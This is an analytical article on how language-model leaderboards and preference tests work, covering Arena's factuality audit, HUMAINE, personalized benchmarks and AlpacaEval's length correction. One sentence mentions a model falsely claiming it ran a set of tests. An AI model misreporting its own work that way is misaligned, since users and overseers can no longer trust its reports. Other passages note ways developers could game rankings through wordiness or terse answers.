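In an example with only two models, model A wins 55% of the votes against model B but averages 0.40 on factuality. If the formula averages each loss over its own battles, a 25% weight on factuality makes the best-fitting win rate for A 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.40, or about 51%. A's lead shrinks from 35 rating points to 9, and B overtakes it only once the factuality weight passes one third. Arena writes that at 25%, models that are not factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". That may be true of very inaccurate models, but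 a popular model that is moderately less accurate can stay ahead.

Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains the 25% as a compromise, partly because the verification is "very pedantic" and may not match what people find useful. No experiment determined the figure. Users have to switch the adjustment on, and the standard ranking still uses unadjusted votes.

### Responses that make no claims

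A response can avoid errors by making no claims, so Arena needs a rule for battles where one or both responses contain nothing to verify.

| Claims in the battle | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both responses make verifiable claims | Calculated from the gap in average truth |
| Only one does, and its claims are true on the whole | Tie |
| Only one does, and its claims are false on the whole | Loss for the response with the claims |
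| Neither does | No factuality result; the vote still counts |

Under these rules, a response that makes no claims can tie or win but never lose. For example, a refusal ties with a detailed, accurate explanation and beats one that is mostly wrong. Arena accepts this because it intends the factuality results to capture only the harm of confident false statements, and because users are likely to vote against a refusal. The approach therefore depends on giving votes substantial weight. If the factuality results had a weight near 100%, a developer could improve a model's rating by training it to say less.

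Averaging has a similar effect when both responses make claims. A response with ten claims, nine of them true, scores lower than a response with a single true claim. The average also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong publication date counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine. The audit also misses errors that can't be found by checking websites, such as a model's false statement that it ran a set of tests.

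### What the audit found

Arena checked over 2 million claims. About 1.3 million came from roughly 130,000 battles in its text ranking, and 700,000 came from roughly 40,000 battles in its search ranking, where models can look things up. At least one response contained a verifiable claim in 76% of text battles and 88% of search battles. Responses averaged five claims in text and nearly ten in search.

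The verifiers judged 87% of text claims and 89% of search claims to be true. If errors were independent, about half of text responses with five claims would contain at least one error (1 − 0.87^5 ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster in certain responses, so the actual share should be lower. Models were most accurate in mathematics and least accurate on legal and government questions.

Arena then plotted each model's rating against the factuality weight.

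| Models | Change in rating as the weight grows |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok | Rise or stay level |
| Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini | Fall or stay level |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 | Fall sharply |
| Most open models | Fall, except Mistral Medium 3.5 and Tencent's Hy3 preview |

Accuracy also varied within companies. Grok 4 was fairly accurate, its 4.1 successors were much worse, and later versions recovered. Among Google's models, the old Gemini 2.5 series remained the most accurate. Preference scores rose over time at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's models also improved steadily in factuality. These results cover models available in July 2026, so they leave out several leaders in October's ranking that were released later.

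Most of the models with the highest preference scores fell as the weight grew. Some of this fall would occur even if popularity did not come at the expense of truth, because models at the top of one ranking tend to place lower on any second ranking that is only loosely related to the first. The correlation across all models is better evidence. It was positive but weak, so more popular models were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Arena calls the two measures "largely orthogonal", meaning close to unrelated.

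The verifiers are AI systems too, and Arena does not name the underlying models in its post. Adjusting the probabilities corrects for verifiers being too confident or too lenient overall, but it can't correct every individual mistake. Mistakes that favour certain models would distort the ranking more than mistakes that affect all models equally. This could happen if a verifier made the same factual errors as models from the same company. Arena reported in September 2026 that language models acting as judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Checking a claim against web sources leaves less room for such a bias than picking the better response, but the differences between companies would be more convincing if separate checks with verifiers from several companies showed the same differences.

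### How often voters choose the correct response

Jung and colleagues examined how people vote when one response to a mathematics prompt is right and the other is wrong, which a weak correlation across models does not show. They started with 8,035 mathematics prompts from their Arena data and used GPT-5.2 to pick out the 2,773 that had a definite, checkable answer. They then had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash independently mark the responses, and kept the 2,143 pairs on which the two models agreed.

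Both responses were correct in 67% of these pairs, exactly one was correct in 23%, and both were wrong in 10%. The paper's main figure is that voters chose the correct response 74% of the time, with a sampling error of about four points. It covers only the roughly 490 pairs in which exactly one response was correct. The other 26% may include ties as well as votes for the wrong response. Voters tended to make mistakes on complex formulas and on calculations that require precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

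Jung and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.71 between correctness and preference, without stating what it covers. It is most likely a correlation across models, between each model's accuracy and its win rate, since the paper also ranks models by accuracy. For example, minimax-m1 came first in mathematics by votes and fourth by accuracy. A correlation across all 2,143 pairs would be below 0.5, because in 77% of them the responses were both right or both wrong, and voters still often picked a winner. In pairs with exactly one correct response, voters chose it 74% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.48 if there were no ties. The correlation for these pairs would reach 0.71 only if about two-thirds of the remaining 26% were ties.

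The 74% may not apply to other questions. Requiring the two AI markers to agree probably removed some of the hardest problems, on which voters would do worse. Some voters also knew the answer already, such as those who tested models by asking how many r's are in "strawberry" (205 prompts in the full dataset). Someone who doesn't know the answer may find it harder to spot a mistake.

Chiang and colleagues had earlier compared voters with experts, who were Berkeley graduate students using a search engine to check facts. The experts judged 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo, spending three to five minutes on each. The original voters agreed with individual experts 72.8% to 83.1% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time for the first pair of models and 79.4% for the second. Chiang and colleagues attribute the lower agreement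 between voters and experts mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That explanation fits the first pair, but for the second, one expert agreed more often with the voters than with the other expert. The experts did favour the stronger model more consistently, giving GPT-4 Turbo 82.5% to 89.4% of the wins, compared with 76.3% and 81.2% from voters.

Voters therefore choose the correct response more often than not when only one is correct, but often the two responses don't differ in correctness. When both mathematics responses were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. For more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there", they picked one 79% of the time, although the responses barely differed. Jung and colleagues looked for stylistic reasons in the mathematics votes and found no single preferred style, since about half of the winning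 responses were concise and about half were elaborate.

### Benchmarks that predict preference

The strongest opposing evidence is in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025). They tested four Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on 160 benchmarks and benchmark subsets. More than 2,000 paid annotators compared each model with GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people judged each comparison on a seven-point scale.

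Most benchmarks correlated strongly with human preference. Parts of MMLU were among the best predictors, as was HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks on which the small InstructGPT had trailed GPT-3. But models with higher benchmark scores got lower human ratings for safety and for their responses to prompts that invited dishonesty or harm. Human ratings for language help and open question answering showed no clear relation to most benchmarks, although some of the benchmarks consist of open questions.

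The human data are extensive, but each correlation is calculated from only four points, one per model. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The models also belong to one family and differ mainly in size. Any two qualities that improve with size will correlate, so the study can't show whether annotators preferred accuracy or some other benefit of larger models.

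Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations, and they interpret these as aspects of performance. But data from four models can never produce more than three such dimensions. They also predicted each model's human ratings from about 150 benchmark scores, using a method fitted to the other three models. The predictions were close, but the researchers warn against reading much into them with so few models.

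*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* covers far more models and reaches a more limited conclusion. Simple benchmark totals barely predicted how the preference judges ranked the largest models, so the researchers gave each of about 21,000 benchmark questions its own weight. They fitted the weights on smaller models so that weighted scores would follow the preference ranking, then tested them on the largest ones. Rank correlations with preference rose from 0.04–0.20 to 0.33–0.71.

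Benchmark answers can contain information about preferences that a simple total doesn't show. Extracting it took around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, though about 20 models would have been enough if the researchers had known in advance which to pick. The method predicts the preferences of reward models rather than real users, and it works only if the benchmark is already positively related to those preferences.

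### Why the correlations differ

Accuracy and preference can be closely related in one study and almost unrelated in another. In a made-up example, seven models have the following accuracy scores and Arena-style ratings.

| Model | Accuracy | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1400 |
| B | 55% | 1435 |
| C | 70% | 1440 |
| D | 84% | 1480 |
| E | 86% | 1495 |
| F | 87% | 1465 |
| G | 89% | 1490 |

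The correlation between accuracy and rating is 0.94 across all seven models and 0.12 among the four strongest, D to G. Voters behave the same way in both cases, but differences in accuracy among the top four are too small to outweigh everything else that affects a vote.

Single battles show how this happens. Suppose D and G answer the same questions and make mistakes independently. Exactly one of them is correct 23% of the time (0.84 × 0.11 + 0.16 × 0.89), which happens to match the share in the mathematics data. Suppose also that voters then choose the correct response 74% of the time, that they otherwise favour neither model, and that there are no ties. G's win rate is

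0.5 + (0.74 − 0.5) × (0.89 − 0.84) = 51.2%

Five extra points of accuracy add only about 8 rating points. If voters slightly preferred D's style and chose D in 53% of the battles that accuracy doesn't decide, G's win rate against D would fall to 48.9%, and D would rank higher despite being less accurate. The same style advantage would not be enough to put A ahead of G. G would still win 60.5% of their battles, compared with 61.8% if there were no difference in style.

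Within single battles between D and G, the correlation between being the more accurate response and winning is about 0.23. Voters usually choose the more accurate response when there is one, but the correlation is low because the two responses are equally accurate in 77% of battles. As models improve and more battles contain two correct responses, votes carry less information about accuracy.

The differences between the real studies fit this pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues compared models that differed tenfold in size. The top ten models in Arena's October 2026 ranking were within 31 points of one another. Under the assumptions above, accuracy alone could produce a 31-point lead only if one model were about 19 percentage points more accurate than the other.

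Arena's factuality score also differs from benchmark accuracy because models in the audit choose which claims to make and aren't penalized for refusing. On a benchmark, every model faces the same questions and gets no credit for a refusal. Long responses full of facts may win votes for being thorough, but they contain more claims that can be wrong. That would weaken the correlation even among models of very different strength, and verifier errors would weaken it further.

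The overall ranking can be a poor guide for work that depends on precision. None of the eight Claude models in Jung and colleagues' data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. According to an explanation the researchers generated with a language model, Claude won those votes because it was correct and precise with structured data. Prompts in this category were rare, so they had little influence on the overall ranking.

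## HUMAINE and individual preference tests: whose preferences are measured

Arena's ratings show what its visitors prefer, but little is known about who they are. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared models and researchers recorded their age, ethnicity and politics. Younger and older participants ranked the models differently, so a ranking that combines everyone's votes may not suit a particular group, and may suit a particular person even less.

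### How HUMAINE sampled and weighted its participants

Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns (the median was six), they chose a winner or called a tie on five dimensions: task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the model interacted; trust, ethics and safety; and overall preference. Sending identical messages keeps the comparison controlled, but a follow-up question that suits one model's answer may not suit the other's. The study covered 28 models and collected 119,890 judgements, about 24,000 on each dimension. The researchers work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, so they have an interest in showing that paid panels give better results than self-selected voters.

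In stratified sampling, researchers divide a population into groups, called strata, and recruit a planned number of people from each. HUMAINE has 22 strata. Ten are in the US (three age groups, four ethnic groups and three political groups) and twelve are in the UK, with five political groups instead of three. The strata overlap, so a Hispanic Democrat aged 25 belongs to three of them and could take part once for each. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

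Groups of similar size in a sample are easier to compare, but groups that are small in the population then have too much influence on the overall result. Researchers correct this by weighting each group by its share of the population. Suppose half of a sample is under 35, compared with 30% of the population. The younger half prefers model A to model B 60% of the time, and the older half does so 45% of the time. In the sample, A wins 52.5% of comparisons. After weighting, A's win rate is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 45%, or 49.5%, so B is ahead.

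HUMAINE applies the weights to ratings instead of votes. Each model has a base rating plus an adjustment for every age, ethnic and political group, and its final rating is

base rating + (1/√3) × (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average politics adjustment)

The averages use each group's share of the population. Petrova and colleagues say the shares come from census data, but neither country's census records which party people support, so the political shares must come from another source. The adjustments are based on little data, because 28 models form 378 possible pairs and each stratum has an average of only five to seven comparisons per pair. The calculation therefore uses partial pooling, which keeps a group's adjustment close to zero unless the votes clearly support a larger one.

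Adding the adjustments together assumes that being over 55 has the same effect on a Labour voter as on a Conservative. The researchers checked this assumption using tie rates. Particular combinations of age and party explained only 7% of the variation in US tie rates, but particular combinations of ethnicity and party explained 50% of the variation in the UK. Some of those UK combinations had very few observations, such as 26 for Black supporters of Reform UK. The check is also indirect, because tie rates measure how decisive people are, not which model they prefer.

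Weighting also can't correct for traits the researchers left out of the weights, such as education, gender or income. If people who take paid online studies use chatbots more than others of the same age, ethnicity and politics, the weighted results will still overrepresent frequent chatbot users.

### Rankings by age

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek's V3 came second, followed by several models with similar scores, including Mistral's Magistral Medium and two versions of Grok. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the ranking is no guide to current ones, but the differences between groups of participants are still informative.

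On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Among people aged 18 to 34, Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK. Among those aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both countries.

Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores and a few votes could reorder them. But the strata were similar in size, so noise should move ranks by roughly similar amounts for age, ethnicity and politics, and the extra movement for age is probably real. Its cause is less clear, because participants chose their own topics. Older people may want different things from the same answer, or they may ask about subjects on which different models do well.

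Older participants also called more ties. From the youngest group to the oldest, the tie rate rose from 9.7% to 12.5% for overall winner and from 32% to 39% for task performance. For communication style, it stayed between 17% and 20% in all age groups.

Rankings also depended on the dimension. Grok 3 came second for task performance and eighth for communication style. Magistral Medium came second for smooth interaction and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. The paper names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best model for communication style in one place and DeepSeek V3 in another.

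### What a tie means

Participants called a tie in 65% of judgements about trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% of judgements about the overall winner. To handle ties, HUMAINE extends the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

Here η is the first model's advantage over the second, and ν measures how readily people call a tie on that dimension. The probability that the first model wins has e^η as its numerator instead of ν. For two equal models, a ν of 0.22 gives 10% ties and a ν of 3.7 gives 65%. A model with an advantage of 0.3 wins 58% of comparisons and loses 32% when ν is 0.22, but wins 23% and loses 13% when ν is 3.7. The same advantage produces far fewer decisive judgements when ties are more common, which makes rankings on trust less certain.

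The high tie rate could mean that the models were equally trustworthy, or that participants could not tell which was more trustworthy. Petrova and colleagues mention both explanations and lean towards the second, because ordinary conversations rarely test a model's ethics. By their count, 72% of the conversations were requests for information, often about topics like sport, technology and cooking. Someone who asks two models for a recipe learns little about how either would respond to a dangerous request.

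Other evidence favours the second explanation. HUMAINE's definition of this dimension includes reliability, and Arena's factuality audit found that models differ in how often their claims are true. People who don't check the claims cannot see that difference. The audit covered newer models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Even the decisive judgements may not be specifically about trust. In a pilot study, 514 people rated models on 30 qualities, and the researchers tried to group the ratings into five dimensions. Some estimated correlations between dimensions were above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation and suggests that people were not distinguishing between those dimensions. Trust and safety was more distinct than the others, but it still rose and fell with general performance.

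Researchers could decide between the explanations by offering "equally good" and "can't tell" as separate answers. They could also include conversations in which one model gives advice that experts know to be dangerous, and see whether participants still call a tie. Petrova and colleagues recommend designing scenarios of this kind. Without them, a 65% tie rate is not evidence that the models are equally safe.

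### Panels, PRISM and self-selected voters

| | HUMAINE | PRISM | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 23,404 people in the US and UK | 1,500 people in 75 countries | Anyone who visits the site |
| What researchers know about them | Age, ethnicity and politics | Background, and what each person says they want from AI | Very little |
| Main strength | Estimates for groups within two countries | Links people's choices to their stated values | Very large numbers of votes on users' own prompts |
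| Main weakness | Covers two countries | About 20 people per country on average | Voters choose themselves |

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, covers far more countries than HUMAINE. It averages 20 people per country, so it can show that preferences vary but can't give a reliable ranking for most countries. HUMAINE can estimate how Americans over 55 differ from younger Americans, but it provides no evidence about people in India or Brazil.

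A self-selected sample can still give the same winner. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the strongest model overall in votes from Arena. Self-selection matters more when groups disagree, because the result then depends on how many people from each group vote. Arena's public data make this hard to check, since the only information about voters that Khalaf and colleagues found there was the language of the prompts.

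### When the average winner is a second choice

Suppose 60% of users belong to group 1 and 40% to group 2, and they compare models A, B and C.

| Comparison | Group 1 | Group 2 | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 70% | A wins 35% | A wins 56% |
| A against C | A wins 80% | A wins 80% | A wins 80% |
| B against C | B wins 80% | B wins 80% | B wins 80% |

Model A tops the leaderboard and wins 56% of its direct comparisons with B (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 35%), a lead of about 42 rating points. But it is the second choice of group 2, which makes up 40% of users. Giving everyone A would match the user's preference in that same 56% of comparisons, while giving each group its favourite would match it in 68% (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 65%).

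The winner also depends on who votes. A stays ahead of B only if group 1 makes up more than 43% of the voters, so a site that attracted mostly people from group 2 would rank B first, even if no user's preferences changed.

Khalaf and colleagues found real cases of this kind by splitting Arena's votes by prompt language. For each pair of models, they calculated how often two different language groups, drawn in proportion to their share of the votes, would favour opposite models. For the five pairs with the most disagreement, the groups differed 42% to 47% of the time, usually because voters writing in English disagreed with those writing in other languages. For example, Claude Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but voters writing in other languages were much more favourable to Gemini.

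These are the five most extreme pairs, so chance probably makes their reversals look larger than they are. The reversals may also reflect the models' ability more than users' taste, if one model writes better Polish or Chinese. The cause hardly matters to someone choosing a model for Polish speakers, but a developer would need to know it to improve the model.

Khalaf and colleagues propose replacing the single winner with a lottery, which assigns a probability to each model. They choose the probabilities that give the best result for whichever group does worst. In the example above, if everyone gets A, group 2 prefers the response it gets to B's only 35% of the time. A lottery that picks A 57% of the time and B 43% raises this to 41%, and group 1 then also prefers the response it gets to A's 41% of the time. On the Arena data, the ordinary version of the method, which ignores groups, chose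 only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version that protects the worst-off group divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

On votes held back for testing, the second version improved the result for the worst-off groups and slightly lowered it for the best-off. The researchers found similar results when they divided HUMAINE's votes by ethnic group. A company that knew which group a user belonged to would have little reason to serve models at random, since it could give each group its favourite. The lottery is more useful for deciding which models to keep available.

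### Do individual rankings differ from the average?

People within a group also disagree. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. They then calculated the rank correlation between each user's ranking and the ranking based on everyone's votes. This correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

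The researchers calculated the ratings with both the Bradley-Terry model and Elo, the chess system, which starts every model at the same rating and adjusts it after each result. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry and 0.43 with Elo. They conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

A low correlation can also come from having too few votes. Reliability, in the statistical sense, is the share of the variation in a set of ratings that reflects real differences and not chance. If the ranking based on everyone's votes has almost no error, then

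observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the individual ranking)

If someone's true preferences correlate with the average at 0.8 but the reliability of their ranking is only 0.1, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √0.1, or 0.25, so a person who mostly agrees with the leaderboard would appear to agree with it only weakly.

Reliability could be this low. The 115 users sent an average of 59 different prompts each, so each of the 20 models appeared in about six of a typical user's battles. Six decisive battles against evenly matched opponents give a model's rating a standard error of about 142 points on the 400-point scale. If the models' true ratings for that user had a standard deviation of 100 points, the reliability would be 100² / (100² + 142²), or about 0.33, and a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.46, close to the Elo result. For a user with only 25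 votes, the same correlation would appear as about 0.33.

This kind of noise can't easily explain such a low Bradley-Terry result, because the reliability would have to be below 0.003 to reduce a correlation of 0.8 to 0.04. Most likely, the method fails with so few votes. When a model has won all of its battles, the rating that best fits the data is infinite, so the software has to stop at an arbitrary large number. A model that wins its only battle can then rank above one that wins nine out of ten.

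The Elo result is evidence against the idea that people's preferences are unrelated to the average, because it comes from the same people and the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo produces a higher correlation by smoothing each person's ratings towards the aggregate. But each person's ratings use only that person's votes, so any smoothing pulls them towards the equal starting ratings, which contain no information about the aggregate ranking. Since noise tends to lower a correlation, 0.43 probably underestimates how much these users agree with the leaderboard.

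The paper's confidence intervals (0.39 to 0.48 for Elo and −0.01 to 0.10 for Bradley-Terry) show how much the averages might change with a different set of users, but not how noisy each user's ranking is. A direct check would be to split each person's votes in half at random, make a ranking from each half, and see whether the two rankings agree more with each other than with other people's rankings.

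The researchers predicted people's ratings from the topics and writing style of their prompts, with 35% less error than when they predicted the average for everyone (12% less with Bradley-Terry). Noise alone should not produce this result, because chance variation in votes would not be predictable from prompts. However, the test covered only 18 users, and the researchers chose the prediction model's design by its results on those same 18, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new users. The study therefore supports some real differences between individuals, but not its stronger claim that the leaderboard is uninformative for most people.

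### Tests of whether a model serves a given user

Another way to study individual preferences is to tell a model what a user wants, or let it find out, and then score how well its response matches. PrefEval, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a model remembers and follows preferences during long conversations. The user either states a preference, such as wanting only vegan skincare, or implies it, for example by turning down every suggestion that contains animal products. Much later, the user asks for a recommendation. A language model judges whether each response follows the preference, and the score is the share of responses that do. PrefEval also includes multiple-choice questions whose correct answer depends on the preference.

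CUPID tests whether a model can adapt to preferences that vary by context. The same person may want short, formal drafts for work and long, chatty explanations for a hobby. The model receives records of earlier sessions with a user and a new request, and has to infer which preference applies. The benchmark scores both the inferred preference and the response. A model could do well on PrefEval by applying all the information it has about a user, but this would lower its score on CUPID.

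*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) combines problems from ten benchmarks in mathematics, science, logic and social reasoning with 100 invented users to make 10,000 scenarios. In each scenario, the user has a few preferences that matter for the problem, each with a weight. The model being tested starts with no information about the user and can ask up to five questions. A language model grades the response on every preference, and the alignment score is the weighted average of the grades.

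Suppose a patient gives empathy a weight of 0.7 and plain language a weight of 0.3. A generic answer receives 2 out of 5 for empathy and 4 for plain language, so it scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6. PrefDisco compares this with an answer written after the model has questioned the user, and with one written when the model has the full list of preferences. If these score 3.3 and 4.7, the final result is

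100 × (3.3 − 2.6) / (4.7 − 2.6) = 33

A result of 100 means questioning the user worked as well as having the full list, and a negative result means the generic answer was better. For example, if the model's questions led it to use more jargon without showing more empathy, its answer might score 2.3, which gives a result of −14.

The researchers tested 21 models on the ten benchmarks, and 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29.0%) gave a negative result. Li and colleagues describe this as 29.0% of personalisation attempts, but each result is an average over many attempts, so the share of individual answers that got worse could be higher or lower. The negative results range from −0.1, practically no change, to −50.4. Because the formula divides by the gain from having the full list, a small loss can look large when that gain is small.

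Models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to score higher. However, when the researchers fixed the number of questions, a higher number improved alignment on social reasoning but lowered it on mathematics and science.

PrefDisco used simulated users rather than real people. Language models wrote their personalities, their preferences and the grading rules, and each simulated user answered only what it was asked. The advantage is that the researchers know what each user prefers, whereas real people often misreport what drives their choices, as participants did in the email study by Lai and colleagues. But real people also volunteer information, lose patience with questions and change their minds. Language models are poor at predicting individual people's choices, so a preference that a model assigns to a certain personality may be rare among people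 who have that personality.

Human checks on PrefDisco were limited. Three people judged which preferences were relevant in 20 of the scenarios. They agreed only moderately with one another (0.46, where 0 is chance), and accuracy against their majority view was 61.5%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because half of the preferences they saw were supposed to be relevant. A high PrefDisco score shows that a model can discover and apply a written list of preferences, which is useful, but it does not show that actual users would be more satisfied.

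### Scoring correctness and preference on the same response

Adapting to a user can make a model less accurate. In PrefDisco, average accuracy was 65.2% for generic answers, 61.8% when the model had the full list of preferences, and 60.1% when it had to ask for them. Two-thirds of the drop occurred even when the model didn't have to ask. Accuracy fell by 12.1 points on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, but rose by 5.4 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

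Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* that PrefEval would miss such losses because it does not check whether responses are true. Their test, PERG, uses about 7,200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA. A model answers each question twice, once normally and once with a preference about presentation, such as "I prefer practical examples to illustrate concepts". The preference should change the explanation but not the answer. An automated check marks the answer against the key, and a language model rates how well the response follows the preference from 1 to 5. A rating of 3, given for a partial attempt, counts as success.

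A user's preference sometimes changes the model's answer. One model correctly answered "only once" when asked how many times a cat can die. When the user wanted context and background information, it chose "A cat has nine lives" and explained the saying.

Okite and colleagues focus on the breakage rate, the share of previously correct answers that become wrong once the model has a preference to follow. This rate overstates the loss of accuracy, because some wrong answers also become right. They also report how far the sets of correct answers with and without a preference overlap, so these gains can be calculated too. All figures in the table are percentages of the questions that the model answered correctly without a preference.

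| Model | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Net loss | Right answers that became wrong with irrelevant preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.6 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.8 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 16.0 | 0.8 | 20.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 20.6 |

For the last column, the researchers gave the models five preferences unrelated to the question, such as a dislike of team-building retreats. These broke about as many of Llama-3.3-70B's answers as a relevant preference did, so much of the breakage seems to come from adding any extra text to the prompt rather than from tailoring the answer to the user. Of these models, only Mistral-7B had clearly more broken answers with a relevant preference than with an unrelated one. A broken answer still matters to the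 person who would otherwise have received a correct one, even if someone else gains a correct answer.

An evaluation has to score correctness and preference-following on the same response because separate averages don't show how often they occur together. When given a relevant preference, Mistral-7B kept 73.7% of its correct answers and followed the preference 87.6% of the time. Based on those figures alone, the share of responses that did both could be anywhere from 61.3% to 73.7%. The actual share was 66.2%, so about a third of the responses were incorrect, ignored the preference, or both.

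Separate scores can also make a bad method look good. Okite and colleagues tried to reduce breakage by having a model answer the question first and then rewrite its answer to suit the user. For Llama-3.3-70B, breakage fell from 5.6% to 1.1%, failures to follow the preference rose from 4.4% to 5.6%, and the share of responses with either fault fell from 9.0% to 6.5%. The method made Janus-7B, a version of Mistral-7B trained on a wide range of preferences, worse overall. Its breakage fell further, from 21.9% to 5.2%, but its failures to follow the preference rose from 19.5% to 87.4%, and the share of responses with either fault rose from 34.6% to 88.9%.

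## AlpacaEval and its successors: replacing people with automated judges

PrefDisco and PERG both used an automated judge, a language model or reward model that rates responses in place of people. Automated judges can rank models in nearly the same order as human votes do, even though they may predict one person's choice little better than guessing, because random errors cancel out over many comparisons. However, errors that favour one model can reverse a ranking.

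### AlpacaEval and MT-Bench

A developer who changes a model several times a week can't collect new human votes for every version. LMSYS (2024), which then ran Arena, put the cost of evaluating one model with an automated judge at $10 to $25, and listed the cost of Arena's human votes only as "very high". Automated tests are also faster, and they are easier to repeat because the prompts and the judge can stay the same across versions.

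Stanford researchers built AlpacaEval in 2023 to guide the development of Alpaca, an early chat model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe how it works:

1. The test has 805 fixed prompts, which resemble what people typed into Alpaca's public demo.
2. The model being tested and a reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, each respond to every prompt.
3. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads the two responses in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's response is better.
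4. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

If the judge gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three prompts, the win rate would be their average, 60%. Every model faces the same opponent, so the win rates are comparable without a Bradley-Terry calculation. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on preference training, reports that AlpacaEval was validated against 20,000 human annotations.

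MT-Bench, also from 2023, has 80 multi-turn conversations. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared language model judges with 58 experts and thousands of Arena visitors. Strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Chat models varied widely in quality at the time, so many pairs of answers probably had an obvious winner.

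### The length correction

AlpacaEval's judge favoured long responses. Dubois and colleagues showed this by telling models either to be as concise as possible or to answer in as much detail as possible. The table gives some of the resulting win rates in per cent, with the original rate first in each cell and the length-corrected rate second.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
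| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

When instructed to give more detail, GPT-4 Turbo beat its own standard responses 64.3% of the time on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval's creators originally did not control for length because people in their data also tended to prefer longer responses. This became a problem once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard, because developers could raise their models' rankings by making them wordier.

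The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' responses were equally long. It starts with a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

P(tested model wins) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(d/s) + prompt term)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The model term measures how good the tested model is relative to the reference, and the prompt term adjusts for prompts on which the reference model is unusually strong or weak. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first.

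The researchers fit these terms to the judge's existing verdicts, then set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4, a φ of 1, and responses one standard deviation longer than the reference's. Leaving aside the prompt term, the regression predicts a win rate of logistic(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Without the length term, this falls to logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model's apparent lead came entirely from length.

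A developer could try to exploit this correction by cutting off responses to prompts that the model handles badly. The regression would then attribute the poor results to shortness and restore the lost points. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues slightly penalise large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first.

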